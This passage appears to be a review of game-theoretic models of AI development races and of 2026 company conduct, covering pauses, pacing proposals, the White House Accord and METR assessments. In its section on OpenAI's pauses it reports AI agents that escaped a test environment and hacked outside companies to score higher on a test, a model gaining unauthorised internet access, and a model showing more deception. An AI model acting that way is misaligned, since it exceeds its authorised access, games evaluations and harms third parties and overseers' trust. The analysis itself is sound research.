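Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who race in pairs. The developers tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else, rather than working out an equilibrium. Safe developers give up some of their gains in every round to take precautions. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything they have gained.

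In a short race, the final prize matters far more than sales along the way. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round. Two safe developers who share the prize each get 1.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2v(1 − p) | v(1 − p) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. Safety spreads by imitation only if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones (*v* = 1.5), the thresholds for *p* are 33 and 78 per cent.

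| Chance that unsafe work causes a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

In the middle range, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 per cent. In the stag hunt, safe work by everyone is also an equilibrium, but the population still drifts towards unsafe work. Adding developers who play tit-for-tat doesn't change the thresholds.

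In a long race, regular sales matter more to developers than the distant prize. Safe and tit-for-tat developers then take over even when the risk of a setback is 60 per cent, whereas unsafe developers dominate a short race at that level of risk. The chance of being caught cutting corners also matters more than speed in a long race. In both long and short races, having more than two teams widens the range of conditions in which developers choose against their common interest.

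Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, regulation helps only in the middle range of risk and would reduce welfare below it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) starts from the same three ranges and presents voluntary commitments as an alternative. "Welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. A 30 per cent chance of a setback counts as acceptable because the model leaves out harm to anyone else. In an extension, a setback also harms other developers in the race, but not the public.

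### Why companies might build something they expect to regret

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. (The first author is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the forecaster Bruce Bueno de Mesquita.)

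In the model, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing," as quoted in the university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it but has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 20. Building it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a company would rather that nobody built it. But if a rival is about to build it with the same risk, staying out is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8, so racing to be first is the better choice.

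In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of companies passes the critical number. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety, so limiting computing power may not always help. The model also predicts that if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals will slow down too.

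### Racing, pacing or both

These models mostly treat safety as a single decision. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead let companies watch each other and respond. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped.

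If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. The limit is the point where, if its rival stood still, a company's further progress would no longer raise its own profits at a rate above the rate of disaster. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

The limit may not be safe. If progress raises profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, the companies may continue until the rate of disaster also reaches 0.5 a year, which means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year. They accept this much danger because a disaster costs them only their own future profits.

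Racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because a company that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow. But with the paper's illustrative numbers, and time measured in years, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. Disaster would otherwise come within about a year, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping worthwhile. Slow detection alone therefore seems unlikely to keep companies racing until disaster.

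The second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In its model, two companies can change speed at any time, while the safe level of capability rises steadily at a fraction *g* of their top speed. Danger begins when the more advanced company passes the safe level and continues, even during a pause, until the safe level catches up.

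At top speed, a company raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If both race, each company's profits grow at α − β. Pacing together gives up a share 1 − *g* of that growth, so it is worthwhile only if the rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, a share 1 − *g* of the full rate α, so racing remains an equilibrium until the rate of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Between these two thresholds, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, much as in a stag hunt.

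A company may also keep its best models secret for some time before releasing them, so one that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead before its rival responds. The next table applies the paper's formulas to invented values, with α at 0.4 a year, β at 0.35, safety advancing at half of top speed, and companies discounting future profits at 10 per cent a year. The danger is constant once capability passes the safe level.

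| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe level | Equilibrium if capabilities are visible | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Racing | None |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | About 4 months |
| 5% | Racing or pacing | About 21 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | About 5 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any |

Pacing becomes easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety work is faster or companies are more patient. Faster safety work helps because a company gives up less by keeping to the safe level. If safety in this example advanced at 80 per cent of top speed, the range in which both equilibria exist would be 1 to 8 per cent instead of 2.5 to 20 per cent.

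These are clear directional predictions, but the model offers little basis for predicting which equilibrium companies will choose in the middle range. It also predicts an unusual path to pacing. When one company is ahead and chooses to pace, it slows down while the other races to catch up, and they pace together once they are level.

### Why three labs take 18 months in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster labs develop AI when they race than when they coordinate. It covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their own computing power to devote to making models more capable. In the model, racing labs complete this period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it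 to 69 months.

A lab slows down if another month of delay reduces the total danger by enough to outweigh what the lab loses by arriving later. For three racing labs, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

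| Reason to hurry | Common rule | Each racing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Ignoring the danger to the other labs | 0 | 0.50% |
| Hope of winning the prize | 0 | 7.50% |
| Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | 0.25% | 8.25% |

A common rule needs a smaller reduction because it counts the danger to every lab and because slowing them all equally doesn't change who wins the prize.

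Gan derives the 7.5 per cent from the model's assumption that racing labs spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research, not from the behaviour of real labs. At that level, another month of delay would reduce the danger by 8.25 per cent, and impatience and disregard for other labs would offset only 0.75 of this. The labs would therefore slow down unless the prize offset the remaining 7.5. Gan sets π at one half and then chooses a κ of 0.075 a month to make up the difference. With these values, a lab with a year's head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning.

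Racing is therefore an input to this model, so finding that real labs race would not support the model. The 18 months and the accompanying 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are also inputs, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's outputs describe what would happen if something changed.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
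|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs (assumed) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The prize seems to explain most of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the prize's dependence on speed first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds, removing that dependence closes only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, labs do not choose the assumed speed at any value of κ.

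The 69-month figure should also be treated with caution because it requires labs to spend almost nothing on capability research. That looks attractive partly because the model leaves out what labs earn from customers in the meantime. If the extra delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

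The most practical disagreement between these models is over whether rivals should see each other's progress. It comes largely from their different assumptions about what there is to see.

| Model | What becomes visible | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Higher than if teams know nothing; higher or lower than if each knows only its own capability |
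| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable each state is | Usually lower than with private knowledge |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping | Whether a rival has stopped | Usually lower, but sometimes higher when trust is limited |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | A rival's unreleased models | Lower where hidden progress would prevent pacing |
| Gan | The research findings themselves | Lower |

In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose their level of safety once. They can't reward restraint or punish a rival for cutting corners, so the information only helps them decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can respond to what they see, so a company can slow down expecting its rival to follow, and the rival can retaliate if the company tries to sprint ahead in secret.

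The two results are compatible. Publishing a ranking that shows two companies nearly tied could make both less careful, and letting inspectors confirm that one company has slowed down could make the other slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model has an exception when companies suspect that a rival will never stop. Faster news then makes it more tempting for each company to keep going until it sees its rival stop, and if both wait, neither stops. In their illustration, each company thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium if news takes more than about 28 months on average, but not if it takes between about 7 and 28 months. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, the problem arises only if each company puts the chance that its rival is willing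 to stop at between about 7 and 12 per cent.

Gan's open-source result is that if every lab publishes its findings immediately, all labs advance together and none can gain a lead, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. If labs published only test scores, rivals would learn who was ahead but get no help catching up. Real publication is slower and less complete than in the model, and Gan notes that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would benefit too.

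The models also differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. UChicago Harris reports that a credible commitment should lead competitors to slow as well. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. This achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Rivals' responses in that model depend on the size of the prize, and near the starting point rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint. In the pacing model, the response depends on which equilibrium the companies are in, and a rival following the racing equilibrium keeps racing.

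Several of the models predict that more companies mean more danger, but this agreement can be misleading because they make different assumptions about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total of resources among more companies, while in Gan's model every new lab brings its own computing power. Gan also assumes at first that each lab's share of the danger shrinks as labs are added. If each new lab instead adds the same amount of danger, labs may spend less on capability research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

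All of these models assume that going faster, or spending less on safety, makes disaster more likely, so their general conclusion that competition can be dangerous follows partly from that assumption. The trade-off between speed and safety would be weaker if customers strongly preferred safer systems, or if safety research also made AI systems more capable. The models' predictions about the direction of particular effects are a better test of them than the general conclusion is.

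### Predictions that evidence could test

- A leading company takes fewer precautions after learning that its closest rival has nearly caught up (Armstrong and colleagues).
- Companies take more care after making a binding promise to share the winner's profits (Bova and colleagues).
- Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning (Emery-Xu and colleagues).
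- A state that is behind uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is capable and the rivalry is very hostile (Stafford and colleagues).
- Developers cut more corners when they expect the race to end soon than when they expect it to last, if the danger is the same (Han and colleagues).
- When more companies share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of them on speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues).
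- Extra resources for each company reduce the risk of catastrophe in a market with few companies and increase it in a crowded one (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues).
- When companies can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped, they stop sooner after reaching the point where neither wants to continue alone (Fudenberg and Koh, stopping model).
- Pacing is more common when safety research advances faster, when companies believe the danger is greater, and when less time passes between building a model and revealing it (Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model).
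- When pacing begins with one company ahead, the leader slows first and the follower keeps racing until they are level (Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model).
- If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow much less than they would under a rule that bound them all (Gan).
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not slow capability research, because it sets no limit on speed (Gan).

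## Tests of AI race models in experiments and company behaviour

In a simplified race, experimenters can make a player fall behind or make shortcuts more dangerous and see how the player responds, but the players have far less at stake than AI companies do. Researchers can't impose these conditions on real companies. The companies' conduct is more relevant but harder to interpret, because several conditions usually change at once and the companies choose what to disclose.

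### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to run rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe work at the same time. Safe work moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe work by 1.5. Unsafe work also earned more right away, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100, or 50 in a tie.

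At the end, a winner could lose everything it had earned. The probability of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A loser kept its small earnings regardless of how it had played.

Han also co-wrote the imitation model described earlier, in which safe work spreads in a short race once the risk passes 78 per cent. A maximum risk of 90 per cent should therefore produce more Safe play than a maximum of 60 per cent. The experiment's rules differ from the model's, but Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered the same prediction in advance. They also predicted that players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often those players chose Unsafe.

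Neither prediction held. The 60 and 90 per cent groups played Unsafe almost equally often, and players' choices between gambles did not predict their choices in the race. Han helped to develop the theory, which makes this negative result more credible than the same result from a critic.

The theory's predictions were also far from what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evolutionary model of this game, at its main settings, predicts Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time over the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit afterwards by assuming much noisier imitation. Players in the model almost always copy a strategy that earns 50 more at the main settings, but only about 62 per cent of the time at the fitted settings. With that much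 noise, the model can match the averages but explains little about why people behaved as they did.

Raising the maximum risk may have had little effect because a player needed only one Unsafe move to get ahead. The table shows average payoffs, calculated from the rules, for a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
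|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe throughout | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine carries a risk of only 10 per cent and wins the whole prize instead of half. A real rival would see the move and could respond, so the gain would often be smaller. But the temptation to play Unsafe once hardly depends on the maximum risk.

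Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group in a later wave, after seeing the first results. That group played Unsafe moderately more often than the other two, as the theory predicts. (One figure caption reverses the difference, but the regressions and the discussion both give this direction.) The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for players' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other. Because the group joined later, it may also have differed from the others in other ways.

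### Did falling behind make players less careful?

After both registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Patterns found this way can be coincidences, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing so were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But the estimate was less than half as large, and just missed statistical significance, in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of Unsafe play.

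The paper's regressions only partly support the claim in its title that falling behind drives unsafe development. The next table shows how the odds of playing Unsafe change with each step a player is ahead, based on the regression most favourable to that claim.

| What happened in the last round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
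| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind took more risks after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but if they had just played Unsafe themselves, they were, if anything, less likely to do it again. The first result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out players' opening moves.

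Copying a rival's moves fits models in which companies watch and respond to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, but not models in which each company chooses its level of safety once. However, people copy each other in most repeated games, so the finding may have little to do with racing. The experiment can't test models in which one company's disaster ruins everyone, because the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. Its results on position are too mixed to support the prediction that a capable laggard will gamble, and players in Zizzo's patent race experiment also mostly failed to respond to the gap between competitors as predicted.

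### Language models as players

Fernández Domingos and Han later worked with a larger team to have language models play the same game. The table shows how often each of six models and the people in the original experiment chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. A third Gemini model, not listed, was in the same range as the two that are.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
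| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but Pham and colleagues found little other resemblance. They compared all the players' sequences of moves with eleven common patterns. People showed every pattern, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the maximum risk.

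The team also ran races with three to five language models, and Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. In those races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which seemed to support the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading.

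A change of wording should not reverse a strategic response, and some models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its moves also changed with the story around the game, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Larger models may keep track better, but until someone shows that they do, races between language models are poor evidence about the theory and even poorer evidence about how companies behave.

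### Anthropic's pledge and Google's releases

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Sarah Myers West, who helps run a research institute critical of the industry, described the old policy as a promise to stop building systems the company couldn't control. The title of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* attributes the change to competition.

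If that is right, the decision supports the mechanism in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which companies keep racing because others are racing, and it fits the racing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. But the decision may have had other causes. Anthropic's sales were growing quickly, which made any pause more expensive even without a rival. A company may also drop a rule because it has found it hard to apply.

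The episode can't test the prediction that a binding promise to go slowly makes rivals slow down too. Anthropic was able to withdraw its promise, so rivals never had good reason to rely on it.

Google's releases that autumn also look like racing. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks by the count of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Like the disk-drive makers, Google kept competing although it was behind, as the research-race models predict when a laggard can copy or overtake the leader.

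A short gap between releases doesn't show that Google tested its models less. If a company spends six months building and testing each model but starts a new one every two weeks, it will release one every two weeks without hurrying any of them. Companies also release several versions of one underlying model for different uses. To find out whether competition reduced testing, researchers would need to know when testing began and ended for each model.

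### OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

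A model in which every company always goes as fast as it can doesn't allow for these pauses. The pauses fit the prediction of several other models that companies slow down when they think the danger has grown. However, OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, which exposed it to lawsuits and angry customers, and a company can pause after an accident without intending to slow its overall progress. Between the pauses, in early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes as a major advance.

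Rivals showed little sign of following OpenAI's September pause. Google's four releases began at about the time the pause ended. This is consistent with Gan's model, in which other labs barely respond when one slows down alone. But eleven days is probably too short for a rival to change its plans, and outsiders could not tell at the time how long the pause would last.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against simple racing. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay in front, whereas OpenAI gave up a release while Google and Anthropic were close behind or level. The loss was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The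 tests also reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, faults that few customers would accept, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel as well.

However, other evidence about OpenAI is consistent with racing. In September The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Managers who feared losing time to a rival would behave this way, but managers with no rivals also ignore warnings, so the case for racing depends on the reasons the executives gave.

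### The campaign for a joint slowdown

While individual companies paused and restarted, their leaders and staff began asking for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. In June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international system for slowing development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

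Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits a stag hunt equally well. It doesn't establish whether a lab would still want to race if it were sure all the others had slowed. If labs would still want to race, they need outside enforcement to slow down; otherwise, reliable information about their rivals might be enough. Employees' preferences may also differ from their companies'.

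Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want such rules because they would bind its rivals as well as itself. The proposal exempts small developers, so it fits poorly with a leading company's wish to keep out small competitors and better with a wish to preserve the current order among the largest developers.

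OpenAI's conduct was less consistent. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. If Bores is right, OpenAI wanted pacing in general but resisted one way to verify it, though it might have done so because it preferred national rules to a different law in each state.

Early in September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best.

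Those statements are the best available evidence for the mechanism in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. People who hold such views and keep working at a leading lab behave as the model predicts. They may also stay because they believe their own lab makes the outcome safer, or because they find the work and the pay hard to leave.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for coordination in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". By then OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported the same general idea, but the American government had not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

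### The antitrust suit and the White House Accord

Competition law, which the race models leave out, is a further obstacle. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm their paying subscribers.

The suit is only an allegation, so it doesn't show that anyone slowed down. But it points to a weakness in the pacing models. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, each company goes slowly because it expects that if it speeds up, its rival will too. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how rival firms keep prices high without a written agreement. American law generally forbids competitors to agree on restricting what they sell, and a company's lawyers may advise against even discussing a common pace. If so, companies might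 keep racing even when both would prefer to slow down and each could see what the other was doing. To predict that, a model would have to include the risk of being sued for coordinating.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, each company training or deploying advanced models should have four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

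1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

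Gan predicted that the Accord would not slow capability research, and nothing since September contradicts that. But the Accord sets no limit on speed, so anyone who had read it could have made the same prediction without a model.

The Accord also does little to make pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium depends on rivals quickly learning about each other's unreleased models, but under the Accord, auditors report to a company's own board. The audits would help with pacing only if the companies also agreed to share some of the results.

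### Did anyone slow down?

The best measurements, from METR, a research group that tests AI models, show progress speeding up while the companies were calling for restraint. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their main estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

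That figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. It also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. But all these estimates are above 1, so none suggests that Anthropic slowed down.

Progress at other companies also seems to have been fast. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration over the past year in OpenAI's published figures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task that publicly released models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

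This acceleration does not prove that the race has become fiercer. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, everything else would have raised it only to about 1.2. A lab working with the same effort and care as before would still have sped up. Race models predict effort and care, and the pace of progress is not a very good measure of either.

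The acceleration could still make pacing harder. In the earlier numerical example of Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing becomes worthwhile once the yearly rate of disaster reaches 2.5 per cent, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 20 per cent. If top speed doubles and profits grow in proportion, but safety work doesn't speed up, those thresholds rise to 7.5 and 60 per cent. The companies would then slow down only if they believed the danger was much greater. AI that speeds up safety research equally would limit this effect.

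In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company in a race has a motive to be slow to notice this, but an honest disagreement about an imprecise threshold would produce the same difference in assessments.

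METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts this problem, since the information that would prove how fast a lab is moving would also help its rivals catch up. Anthropic also had reasons to hide embarrassing material, but that explanation is less likely because METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk.

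### The missing measures of care

To test whether competition makes companies less careful, researchers would need to track testing time and safety spending at several companies and see whether they fall when a rival catches up. Hill and Stein could do something similar for protein structures because a public archive scored them all the same way. METR's assessment covers one company over one period, so it can't show how a rival's progress affects a company's care.

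Anthropic has started to publish some relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The division of computing power is the most useful for testing Gan's model, because reliable figures over time from several companies could replace Gan's assumption about how much racing labs spend on capability research.

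Outsiders would need a way to check such a series. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The site gives no reason. Anthropic has said that it expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, and later figures could confirm or refute that prediction.

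Anthropic's three measures do not include how long it tests a model before release. Companies could easily publish that number without giving rivals much technical help, so it should be a good candidate for a shared standard. They would need to agree on what counts as testing, because otherwise a company could include months of routine automated checks.

### A common limit on training loss

In November Pachocki proposed that companies pace themselves by committing to "common limits" on pretraining loss, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns by predicting text, and the loss is its average error on text it hasn't seen. Lower loss has usually meant a more capable model. Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses over several years.

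On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind". This looks like tit-for-tat in disclosure rather than speed. Each company gave up some secrecy, but neither has promised to slow down.

It is also uncertain whether the disclosure makes the race safer, because race models make conflicting predictions about transparency. Published curves could make nearly level companies less careful, or they could help companies pace their development. Pacing would require recent figures that cover unreleased AI models and that someone outside the companies has checked.

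The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Language models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word. If two models make the same total error of 60 on a passage, but one divides it into 40 tokens and the other into 60, their average errors per token are 1.5 and 1. A limit on error per token would stop the second model first, although the two are equally good. Measuring error per word or character would solve this, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would be easy.

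Cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. The researchers still think the limit would be worth having, because it would give people more time and companies could improve it.

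The limit's largest gap is that it covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In a reply, Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

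The superpowers responded to SALT I's limit on launchers by putting more warheads on each missile. Similarly, if AI companies adopt a limit on pretraining loss but their models keep improving at the same rate through reinforcement learning, the companies will have kept the agreement without slowing the race.

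## Models of AI competition between states

A slowdown in AI development would probably need both the American and Chinese governments, because a rule for American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Two formal accounts published in 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether the two countries would accept a slowdown. The main difference is whether a state's payoff includes the harm it would suffer if AI went wrong.

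### Relative advantage as a prisoner's dilemma

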